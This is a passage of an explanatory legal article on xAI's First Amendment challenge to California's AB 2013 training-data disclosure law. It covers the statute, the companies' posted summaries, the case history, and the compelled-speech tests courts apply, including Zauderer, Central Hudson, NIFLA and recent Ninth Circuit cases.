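# xAI's First Amendment challenge to California's AI training-data disclosure law in the Ninth Circuit

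## What does California's training-data law require, and what has xAI asked the courts to do?

*xAI v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over a California law that requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. It argues that describing its datasets publicly would give competitors information it has paid for and guards closely, and that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee, bars California from forcing it to disclose this. In March 2026, a trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. xAI appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states and heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The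 court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in force.

### The text of AB 2013

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, in September 2024, and its first deadline fell on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 added two sections to California's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines terms, and section 3111 imposes one duty, to post documentation about training data on the developer's own website. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) summarises the June 2024 draft, which covered AI systems in general. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), covers only generative ones.

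The act defines "developer" broadly, as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, which can include changes made by retraining or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, targeted dataset). A business that adapts another company's model may therefore owe its own summary, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advised such businesses to check. The act does not count a company's corporate affiliates or a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so it does not cover tools offered only to them. It applies to companies of any size and to free systems as well as paid ones.

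The disclosure requirement covers systems released on or after 1 January 2022, which includes everything xAI has released, since the company started building models in the spring of 2023. From 2026 on, a developer must post its documentation before making any new system or substantial modification available to Californians.

What the developer must post includes a "high-level summary" of the datasets, and the act lists twelve topics for it:

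1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges will do, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label in a labelled dataset and the general characteristics of an unlabelled one;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie entirely in the public domain;
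6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose;
10. the period over which the developer collected the data, with a notice if collection continues;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
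12. whether development involved synthetic data, which is artificial data modelled on the statistics of real data.

Half of these topics begin with "whether", and a developer could arguably answer most of those with a yes or a no. xAI partly concedes this in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), where it objects to the topics on intellectual property, personal information and cleaning only to the extent that they demand more than a one-word answer. It objects mainly to having to describe where the data came from, how much there is, what kind it is and what it is for.

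Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) warned clients before the deadline that the act does not define "high-level". xAI complains that it cannot tell whether California wants 100 words or 100 pages. The act also has no provision for protecting trade secrets. It does not expressly require a list of individual works, so an illustrator could not expect to look up a particular drawing. But the twelve topics are a minimum, because the act introduces them with "including, but not limited to". It uses much the same phrase to introduce the summary itself as one part of a larger body of documentation. The opening sentence of section 3111 originally read "not be limited to", and a 2025 amendment removed only the "be" from that sentence, as the current version at Counsel Stack shows.

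The law exempts developers from documenting three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. Grok is a general chatbot open to the public, so none of these exemptions applies to it.

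### Who would enforce it

AB 2013 specifies neither a penalty nor an enforcer. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion, and an Assembly committee's analysis of the bill suggested the same. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. The attorney general can ask a court to order the business to comply and to impose civil penalties. Here the breach might be a missing summary, or one that the state considers not detailed enough.

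Both are real possibilities. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has requested money from the fund attached to the Unfair Competition Law to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. But when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, Bonta had not started any enforcement or issued guidance on how much detail he expected, so developers had to guess.

### What two developers posted

OpenAI and xAI have both published their guesses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded to the statute with a help page of fewer than 300 words, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. xAI's response is a little longer and harder to find. It is at the end of a safety framework that xAI (2025) wrote mainly to satisfy a different California statute and dated 30 December, the day after it sued. The table compares the two responses, using the August 2026 version of OpenAI's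 page.

| Topic | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public internet data; data that third parties produced for xAI; data from contractors and (except for Grok 1) users; internally generated data | Public data; data from third-party partners; information from users, human trainers and researchers |
| Purpose | "Maximally truth-seeking" models that speed up scientific discovery | Helping systems understand language and the world, and so aid creativity, research and daily life |
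| Number of data points | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens (the small units into which developers break data) | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | No direct answer | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Intellectual property | Public-domain data, and datasets that xAI "has the necessary rights to use" | Public-domain data, and data that copyright may protect |
| Purchase or licence | Yes, for certain datasets | No direct answer beyond the mention of partners |
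| Personal information | May be present incidentally | May be present, despite steps to reduce it |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be present incidentally | May be present |
| Cleaning and processing | Yes, to help with the various stages of training | Yes, to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | Various times since March 2023; continuing | Since about 2018; continuing |
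| First use | A start date for the training of each model, from August 2023 (Grok 1) to May 2025 (Grok 4.1) | 2021, for all systems together |
| Synthetic data | Yes, including in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Yes |

Neither xAI nor OpenAI names a single dataset, website or seller. On the first topic, "sources or owners", both give broad categories that would fit almost any large developer. xAI gives much more exact dates, but they are when it began training each model, which may not be when it first used a given dataset. OpenAI is clearer about copyright, saying that its training data may include protected material. xAI says only that it has the rights it needs, "including because" it bought or licensed certain datasets. That leaves unclear on what basis it uses the others. It also leaves unclear whether they contain copyrighted work, which the statute requires developers to disclose.

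It is hard to see what a competitor would learn from either text, and xAI says in a footnote to its motion that its own, a "high-level, limited disclosure" posted as a precaution, gives away no trade secrets. Its case rests on the argument, in the same footnote, that the act appears so broad that there is "a material risk" California will find the posting insufficient and demand more. So the lawsuit is largely about a fuller disclosure that xAI has not made and that California, as far as the public record shows, has not yet demanded. Sokhansanj argues that if Bonta were to accept postings like these, the claim that compliance must expose valuable secrets would be much weaker. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also posted a disclosure, and neither it nor OpenAI has sued.

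The next edition of the framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, has no AB 2013 section. The company may have moved the disclosure to another page.

### The claim: compelled speech

Compelled speech is speech that a law requires from someone who would rather stay silent. American courts treat freedom of speech as including the freedom not to speak. The best-known example is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Listing data sources is very different from reciting a pledge, but xAI argues that the protection also covers plain facts. Its motion quotes *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court said the protection extends to "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". It also relies on *Riley* (1988), in which the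 Court rejected a law requiring a factual disclosure from professional fundraisers, who had to tell potential donors what share of their collections actually reached charity.

The Constitution allows the government to require some statements, such as ingredient labels. How strictly a court reviews such a requirement depends on the kind of speech involved, and the parties disagree about which kind this is.

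xAI makes two further claims, that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and that it is too vague to satisfy due process. The vagueness claim is partly "facial", which means that it attacks the law in all its applications. The free-speech claim is "as applied": xAI argues that California may not enforce the law against xAI in particular. Even so, the motion carries the label "action seeking statewide relief" and requests an order that would stop Bonta from enforcing AB 2013, with no express limit to one company.

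### The request: a preliminary injunction

The complaint itself, as a second client alert from Goodwin (2026) describes it, seeks a declaration that the law violates the Constitution and a permanent injunction against its enforcement. Those come at the end of a case, if at all. In the meantime xAI wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would block enforcement while the lawsuit continues. Judges grant one before they have heard the full evidence, so the burden lies on the party that wants it. Citing a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision, xAI's motion sets out four things it had to show:

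- a substantial likelihood that it will succeed on the merits, that is, on the legal claims themselves;
- a substantial threat of irreparable injury, the sort that a later victory could not repair;
- that this injury outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the state;
- that an injunction is in the public interest.

xAI argues that likelihood of success nearly settles the other factors. If the law probably violates the Constitution, the company says, then each day under it is an irreparable injury, and neither the state nor the public has a legitimate interest in enforcing it. xAI also says that it could not undo the disclosure of a secret or recover from the state what it spends on locating and cataloguing old datasets. But these practical harms matter only if California can require that kind of detail, which is a question about the merits. In both courts, most of the dispute has been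 over likelihood of success.

### From the complaint to the Ninth Circuit

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and moved for the injunction on 16 January 2026. The case went to Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal District Court for the Central District of California. Some commentary names a different district; the caption on the amicus brief of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) confirms the Central District.

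Before reaching the merits, Bernal had to decide whether xAI had standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant causes and a court order could cure. Standing was in question because Bonta had taken no action against xAI, and xAI had already posted a disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. But a company can sue before it is prosecuted if it faces a credible threat of prosecution, and xAI had pointed to such a threat. It was plainly a covered developer, the statute left the required detail open, and the state might reject its posting and demand the information it wanted to withhold. Bernal found that xAI had standing, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law.

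He then denied the injunction in an order dated 4 March 2026, though several news reports give the date as 5 March. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims, partly because its evidence was weak. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his statement that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". He denied the motion because xAI had to show that success was likely, and he did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional.

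xAI appealed on 17 March and filed its opening brief on 14 May. California responded on 15 July, defending the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A week later came amicus briefs on the state's side, which outsiders to a case file in order to inform the court. One was from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which explains on its case page, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), why a free-speech organisation would side with a law that compels speech: it thinks accurate information about commercial products helps people decide as consumers and as citizens. xAI replied on 4 September, and the judges heard both sides on 18 November.

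Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should have temporary relief. The company's requests for a declaration and a permanent injunction must wait until the case resumes.

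## What tests do courts apply when a law makes a company disclose facts?

American courts have three tests for laws that compel speech, and the choice of test often decides the case. Strict scrutiny is the default, and laws rarely survive it. The Central Hudson test, for commercial speech, is easier to pass. The Zauderer test is easier still, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that most disclosure laws survive when a court applies it. xAI argues for strict scrutiny, while Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, whose brief supports California, argues for Zauderer.

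### The right to stay silent

In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plates, because the First Amendment protects "the right to refrain from speaking at all".

xAI relies on *Riley* and *Hurley* to argue that the right against compelled speech covers facts as well as beliefs, such as the one expressed in a motto. In *Riley*, the Court treated a statistic that fundraisers had to disclose much as it would treat a required opinion. The Court reasoned that making people say anything they would not otherwise have said "necessarily alters the content of the speech".

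*Hurley* is weaker support than its line about unwanted "statements of fact" suggests. The organisers of a Boston parade did not want a gay, lesbian and bisexual group marching under its own banner, and nobody was asking them to disclose facts. The opinion also accepted that a state may sometimes require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial advertising. xAI acknowledges this in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed at the Supreme Court to support drug manufacturers challenging an Oregon price-disclosure law. *Riley* dealt with charitable appeals, which the Court called "fully protected expression". Neither decision settles how much protection a company has against having to disclose facts about a product it sells.

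### Strict scrutiny as the starting point

A law that requires people to say something is normally content-based, because it dictates the subject of their speech. A viewpoint-based law also favours one opinion on that subject, which courts regard as worse. A rule that every cereal box must list its sugar content is content-based but not viewpoint-based, because it favours no opinion about sugar. Courts apply strict scrutiny by default even to laws like this one. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which generally means that no less restrictive means would achieve that interest.

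The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a California disclosure law in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the 5-4 majority, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*. The law covered clinics that mainly served pregnant women, including centres that try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to post a notice that California offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and unlicensed clinics had to post one saying they had no medical licence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Thomas took the key step from *Riley*, reasoning that a government script changes the content of what a clinic says and that the requirement is therefore presumptively unconstitutional.

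But he didn't have to apply strict scrutiny, because the notice for licensed clinics failed even intermediate scrutiny. The law left out too many clinics to serve its stated purpose, and California had less intrusive ways to spread the information. The notice for unlicensed clinics failed even under Zauderer. California had shown only a hypothetical need for it, and some clinics would have had to post it in as many as 13 languages, in type that drowned out their own message.

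Judge Sandra Ikuta sets out this reasoning in a separate opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019). She reads *NIFLA* as requiring strict scrutiny by default, with two exceptions: disclosures that meet the *Zauderer* conditions, and rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, such as a doctor's duty to obtain informed consent.

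Thomas also wrote that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". The second category is useful for California because a summary of datasets may well be a factual disclosure about a commercial product.

### Central Hudson: the test for commercial speech

The main way for a government to avoid strict scrutiny is to show that the speech is commercial. The core of commercial speech is speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as an advertisement, and courts disagree about what else counts.

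In *Central Hudson* (1980), New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from advertising to promote the use of electricity. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and gave lower courts a test with four steps:

1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the government may ban it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest, which is less than a compelling one.
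3. The regulation must directly advance that interest.
4. The regulation must not be more extensive than necessary.

New York's ban failed at the last step because it covered even advertisements for devices that would save energy. The Court relaxed that step in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), requiring only a reasonable fit between a regulation and its purpose rather than the least restrictive means.

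*Central Hudson* involved a ban on speech, and xAI argues in its Supreme Court brief that the test applies only to restrictions. xAI says that forcing a silent company to talk is "just compelling speech" and that strict scrutiny applies. It supports this with *Michigan Pork Producers* (2003), a Sixth Circuit decision that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds. *NIFLA* gives the argument only limited support, because Justice Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny to a compelled notice only to show that the notice would fail it, and he left open whether strict scrutiny was the right standard.

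### Zauderer: the lawyer's advertisement

The most lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In 1982 Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement seeking clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He worked for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the client won, and his advertisement promised that "if there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients".

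Lawyers use "fees" to mean what they charge and "costs" to mean the other expenses of a lawsuit. A client who lost would owe Zauderer no fee but might still owe costs, and the advertisement did not say so. Ohio reprimanded him for this omission, for printing a drawing of the device, and for offering legal advice. The Supreme Court threw out the parts about the drawing and the advice because both were accurate, but it upheld the part about the omission.

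Justice Byron White wrote that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding accurate facts is "minimal". Unlike a ban, a disclosure rule gives the public more information. And unlike West Virginia in the flag-salute case, Ohio was not telling anyone what to believe about politics or religion. White therefore asked only whether the rule was "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". He found the risk of confusion between fees and costs so obvious that Ohio did not need a survey to prove it.

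White also rejected two arguments that often defeat restrictions on speech. A state requiring a disclosure need not choose the least restrictive means and may address only part of a problem. But "unjustified or unduly burdensome" requirements, he wrote, might still violate the First Amendment by discouraging people from advertising. Justice William Brennan, writing also for Thurgood Marshall, found this "somewhat amorphous". He wanted the state to show that a disclosure directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than reasonably necessary, a test close to Central Hudson's.

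A footnote in the opinion may matter for AB 2013, which does not define "high-level summary". Ohio's courts had never specified exactly what Zauderer should have disclosed. White called this vagueness "unfortunate" and thought that disbarring a lawyer under such an unclear rule might raise serious due-process concerns. He let the reprimand stand because Ohio could reasonably regard the omission as deceptive. On that reasoning, an unclear disclosure duty can be valid, but punishing someone for getting it wrong still requires clearer warning.

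The Supreme Court used the test again in *Milavetz* (2010) and upheld a federal law requiring bankruptcy lawyers and others to identify themselves in advertisements as debt relief agencies. The Court stressed that the law targeted "inherently misleading commercial advertisements", required only an accurate statement and left advertisers free to add more.

*NIFLA* then tightened the test. White had described Ohio's disclosure as "purely factual and uncontroversial" without clearly making that a condition, and Thomas made it one. He also required a link to what the business itself provides. The Ninth Circuit's *CTIA* (2019) combines these decisions. For a law that compels commercial speech to pass, the disclosure must be:

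- purely factual;
- uncontroversial;
- about the product or service that the company provides;
- reasonably related to a substantial government interest;
- neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

### Does Zauderer apply only to misleading advertising?

AB 2013 applies to developers whether or not they advertise, so a narrow answer to this question could mean that Zauderer does not apply.

The narrow view limits Zauderer to disclosures that correct potentially misleading advertising. White wrote about "preventing deception", and both of the disclosure rules that the Supreme Court has upheld under his test corrected advertisements that could mislead. In *United Foods* (2001), where mushroom growers objected to paying for generic mushroom advertising, the Court declined to apply Zauderer because the payments were not necessary to make anyone's advertisements "nonmisleading for consumers".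 In its brief, xAI reasons that the government may require corrections to misleading advertising because a correction is milder than the outright ban it could impose, and that this justification does not apply to a company that has misled nobody.

The broad view relies more on White's reasoning than on his wording. If an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts because facts help consumers, that is equally true of facts about mercury or the origin of meat. The full D.C. Circuit took this view in *American Meat Institute* (2014), which upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. It treated the language about deception as a description of the facts in *Zauderer* and *Milavetz*, and wrote that White's justification "sweeps far more broadly". The Second Circuit had already upheld Vermont's labels for products containing mercury in *Sorrell* (2001), and the Sixth Circuit had upheld cigarette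 warnings in *Discount Tobacco* (2012). The Ninth Circuit joined them in *CTIA*.

If preventing deception is not the only acceptable purpose, something else has to limit what a state can demand. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a less than substantial interest would be enough. The Ninth Circuit requires a substantial interest but defines that as "more than trivial", which excludes little beyond mere "consumer curiosity". In 2014 Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, voted to uphold the meat labels but wrote separately that a general interest in informing consumers could not be enough. Otherwise, he wrote in the passage that xAI quotes, there would be "no end to the information that states could require manufacturers to disclose".

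In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a panel of the D.C. Circuit set a different limit. The case concerned a federal rule on "conflict minerals", whose sale can finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. It would have required some companies to state, in a securities filing and on their websites, that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The panel held that this requirement violated the First Amendment.

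xAI's brief cites the decision for the claim that the Supreme Court has "emphatically and, one may infer, intentionally" confined Zauderer to correcting misleading advertising. That overstates it. The panel could not overrule the full court's decision in *American Meat Institute*, and the limit it drew was around advertising and point-of-sale labels, misleading or not. This is still helpful to xAI, because AB 2013 requires a posting on a website, which need not be part of any advertisement or label.

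The Supreme Court has not decided whether Zauderer applies outside misleading advertising. In *NIFLA*, it judged the unlicensed clinics' notice by Zauderer without deciding that the test applied. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) shows the Court accepting the broader use. But in the passage the group relies on, the Court only instructs lower courts on what to ask when they reconsider two states' social-media laws, and it cites Zauderer without discussing how far the test reaches. In 2019 the phone industry's trade association asked the Court to decide this question. The Court refused to hear the case on 9 December, as SCOTUSblog's *CTIA* shows, and a refusal sets no precedent.

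Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow view as a minority position. Nine of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges in *American Beverage* agreed that *Zauderer* governs compelled commercial disclosures even when the government's purpose is not to prevent deception. An ordinary panel must follow that ruling unless the Supreme Court or another en banc court displaces it.

### Berkeley's cell-phone notice

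A 2015 ordinance in Berkeley, California, required phone shops to give buyers a notice that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The notice also referred buyers to the manual for safe use. The Ninth Circuit declined to block the ordinance in 2017. The Supreme Court vacated that decision after *NIFLA*, and in July 2019 the panel again declined to block the ordinance, by 2-1.

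Judge William Fletcher found that the notice met every element. He held that protecting health is a substantial interest. It did not matter that nobody had proved phone radiation dangerous, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already required manufacturers to put much the same information in their manuals. He found each sentence of the notice literally true. Although people argue about phone radiation, he wrote that the notice did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". The burden was also slight, because a shop only had to display one letter-sized poster or give out a smaller handout, and it could add its own comments.

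The hardest element to decide was whether the notice was "purely factual". Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting, read the notice as a whole. She reasoned that because it opened and closed by mentioning safety, a customer would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, and Berkeley had no evidence of that. The FCC had set its limit around 50 times below the level at which laboratory animals showed harm. Most shoppers would probably read the notice as Friedland did. Fletcher accepted that a literally true statement can still mislead, but did not think this one did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that AB 2013 avoids the problem because xAI writes its own summary and can add any explanation it thinks readers need.

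### San Francisco's soda warning

San Francisco required certain advertisements for sugary drinks to warn that such drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The warning had to fill at least 20% of the advertisement, inside a border. In January 2019, all eleven judges in *American Beverage* agreed that the drinks industry should get its preliminary injunction, but they wrote four separate opinions.

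The majority decided the case on undue burden. The city's own expert had relied on a study in which warnings covering only 10% of the image still appeared to work. Judge Susan Graber concluded that San Francisco had not justified requiring a warning twice that size, or shown that the larger warning would not drown out the advertiser's message. She did not decide whether the warning was factual or uncontroversial, or hold that a 10% warning would be valid.

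The majority's comparison with a smaller warning is hard to reconcile with White's refusal to require the least restrictive means. Ikuta complained that the majority had not explained when a burden becomes undue, and seemed to ask only whether a smaller warning would meet the city's goals. Applied to AB 2013, the same approach would let xAI argue that a shorter summary, with fewer than twelve topics, would inform the public just as well.

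Judge Morgan Christen and Chief Judge Sidney Thomas would have decided the case on the ground that the warning was not purely factual, because "diabetes" covers two diseases and the city had no evidence linking sugary drinks to type 1. Christen wanted courts to check accuracy first when the parties dispute it, because judging whether a message is controversial or burdensome is more subjective. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who holds the narrow view of Zauderer, would have used Central Hudson from the start. In her view, an advertisement's protection depends on whether it is accurate, and it does not lose that protection merely because it is incomplete.

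### California's glyphosate warning

*American Beverage* left some doubt about whether a disclosure that fails Zauderer can still be upheld under Central Hudson. Graber wrote for the majority that a warning that does not meet a lower standard "necessarily does not meet a higher standard". Ikuta disagreed, giving the example of pictures of dying cancer patients on cigarette packets. A court might find them too emotive to be purely factual, yet uphold them under Central Hudson because they directly advance the state's interest in discouraging smoking. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology would also apply Central Hudson to a disclosure that fails Zauderer, but the sentence it quotes from *American Beverage* is Ikuta's, not the majority's.

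The Ninth Circuit used that fallback in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). California's Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals, required a cancer warning for glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The Network for Public Health Law's *National Association of Wheat Growers, et al. v. Bonta* explains that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed the chemical as "probably carcinogenic". Other regulators disagreed. According to Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023), the challengers included sellers of the weedkiller, farmers who used it and companies that processed their crops into food. They had already won a permanent injunction, which the Ninth Circuit upheld 2-1.

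The warning fell outside Zauderer because the court considered it a "controversial, fiercely contested message" that the companies fundamentally disagreed with, as quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The foundation had filed a brief supporting the growers. The warning then failed two steps of Central Hudson. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the court's holding that warning people about a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" does not directly advance the state's interest in health. The warning was also more extensive than necessary, because California had less burdensome ways to spread its message.

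Berkeley won even though scientists also disagreed about phone radiation. The best explanation is that Berkeley was repeating guidance a federal agency had already adopted, whereas California wanted companies to take one side of a dispute among regulators. Even so, the glyphosate decision applied "controversial" well beyond the political disputes Fletcher had in mind. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to a similar ruling on warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods. A company no longer has to show that a disclosure touches on an issue like abortion, because a serious disagreement about whether the required statement is true may be enough.

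## Where has the Ninth Circuit drawn the line in recent disclosure cases?

Berkeley required phone shops, and San Francisco required soda advertisers, to pass on a short text that the government had written. Since 2024 the Ninth Circuit has also ruled on laws that make companies write reports about themselves, covering how they police hate speech, why they raise drug prices, or how much greenhouse gas they emit. In these cases the judges had to decide whether the required speech is commercial at all, a point the label cases mostly took for granted. If it isn't, Zauderer and Central Hudson don't apply and the law has to pass strict scrutiny.

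Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, but that definition is hard to apply to a report. For less clear cases, the Supreme Court identified three signs of commercial speech in *Bolger* (1983), which concerned pamphlets that a condom manufacturer mailed to the public: the speech is an advertisement, it refers to a particular product, and the speaker has an economic motive. A company that writes a report because a statute requires it is not advertising, and it would often rather say nothing. Applied literally, *Bolger* would push many reporting laws toward strict scrutiny.

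### X Corp. v. Bonta: reports on hate speech

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. The companies had to report whether their terms defined certain kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment, and provide any definitions. They also had to describe how they moderated each kind and report how many posts they had flagged. The attorney general would publish the reports.

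X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued Bonta over the law in 2023. The trial judge applied Zauderer and denied a preliminary injunction. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

The panel accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, whose brief for California quotes the decision at length. Terms of service tell users what they are signing up for, much as a warranty does. But AB 587 went further by making a platform restate its practices in "language prescribed by the State", which would reveal its "policy views on intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The panel regarded a company's opinions about its policies, and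 its reasons for them, as "different in character and kind" from the policies themselves.

A platform might remove racial slurs under a general rule against abuse without ever having written a rule about "hate speech". AB 587 would have made it announce that its terms contain no definition of hate speech. Although that statement would be true, many readers would take it as a position on whether hate speech deserves special treatment, a question the platform may have avoided on purpose. Even the count of flagged posts depends on someone first deciding which posts belong in a disputed category.

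Describing AB 587 as a transparency measure did not help California, because the panel found that the law would reveal a private company's views on contested speech. The law failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored. The panel suggested that the state could have informed users by requiring less, for example by having platforms disclose whether they moderated a category of content without also making them define it. This suggestion is somewhat in tension with the panel's own objection, since a yes or no about "disinformation" also reveals something about a platform's politics, though presumably the judges thought it revealed less.

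The panel said that its decision did not conflict with rulings of the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied Zauderer to laws requiring platforms to disclose their moderation policies in general. States could therefore still require platforms to disclose their general moderation policies, but California could not make them explain those policies under controversial categories chosen by the state. The state settled with X Corp. in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

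That left two ways to read the case. On a broad reading, a company's explanation of its own decisions is opinion, and a state can require it only through a law that passes strict scrutiny. On a narrow reading, the problem was the subject matter, and a state may still require explanations of ordinary business decisions. The court soon had to choose between these readings in a drug-pricing case.

### PhRMA v. Stolfi: reports on drug prices

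Oregon's H.B. 4005, the Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018, applies when a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10% or more in a year. The manufacturer must then report the drug's costs, sales revenue and profit to a state agency, along with the factors behind the increase. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, quotes the agency's rule on those factors as requiring "a narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision to raise the price and the size of the increase.

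The agency posts the reports online. The law protects trade secrets from publication, but a public-interest exception lets the agency publish them anyway. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology leaves out the exception, quoting the Ninth Circuit's description of a system that publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the law, writes that trade secrets "aren't immune" without mentioning the protection.

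PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, challenged the law on its face, and the trial court gave it summary judgment on the First Amendment claim. The Ninth Circuit reversed on 26 August 2025 in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh.

Koh began by explaining that the *Bolger* factors fit compelled reports poorly. Courts developed them for "voluntary speech from a regulated commercial entity to a public audience", such as advertising. A manufacturer files its report with Oregon "out of legal obligation, not economic motivation", so asking about its motive would always wrongly suggest that the report is non-commercial. If reluctance made speech non-commercial, the warning on a cigarette packet would not be commercial speech either. Koh noted that courts commonly treat product disclosures as commercial even when they directly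 harm the seller's economic interest.

Koh therefore asked what the report contained and how useful it was to a buyer. Oregon's reports conveyed "product-specific economic information" about drugs already on the market. They served consumers' interest in commercial information and had "no independent expressive meaning". Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* also quotes the opinion's description of the requirement as "closely tethered to the sale of a product". Koh relied partly on *X Corp.*, which had said that speech can count as commercial "even if not a clear fit" with the usual tests, as long as it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction.

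So she took the narrow reading of *X Corp.*, under which an explanation of a price can be commercial speech. The court declined to treat the reports as controversial merely because drug prices are a fiercely debated political issue. Oregon also let manufacturers give their reasons in their own words, whereas AB 587 supplied loaded categories.

The phrase "no independent expressive meaning" clearly fits the parts of the report on revenue and costs, but it is harder to accept for "nonfinancial factors". A manufacturer might have raised a price because its executives believe a cure is worth far more than a treatment, and a truthful report would then contain an argument about the value of medicine. Koh would have to answer that the argument is still attached to a particular price for a particular drug, and that this is enough to keep it commercial. That answer will not satisfy someone who thinks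 *X Corp.* protects a company's reasons as such.

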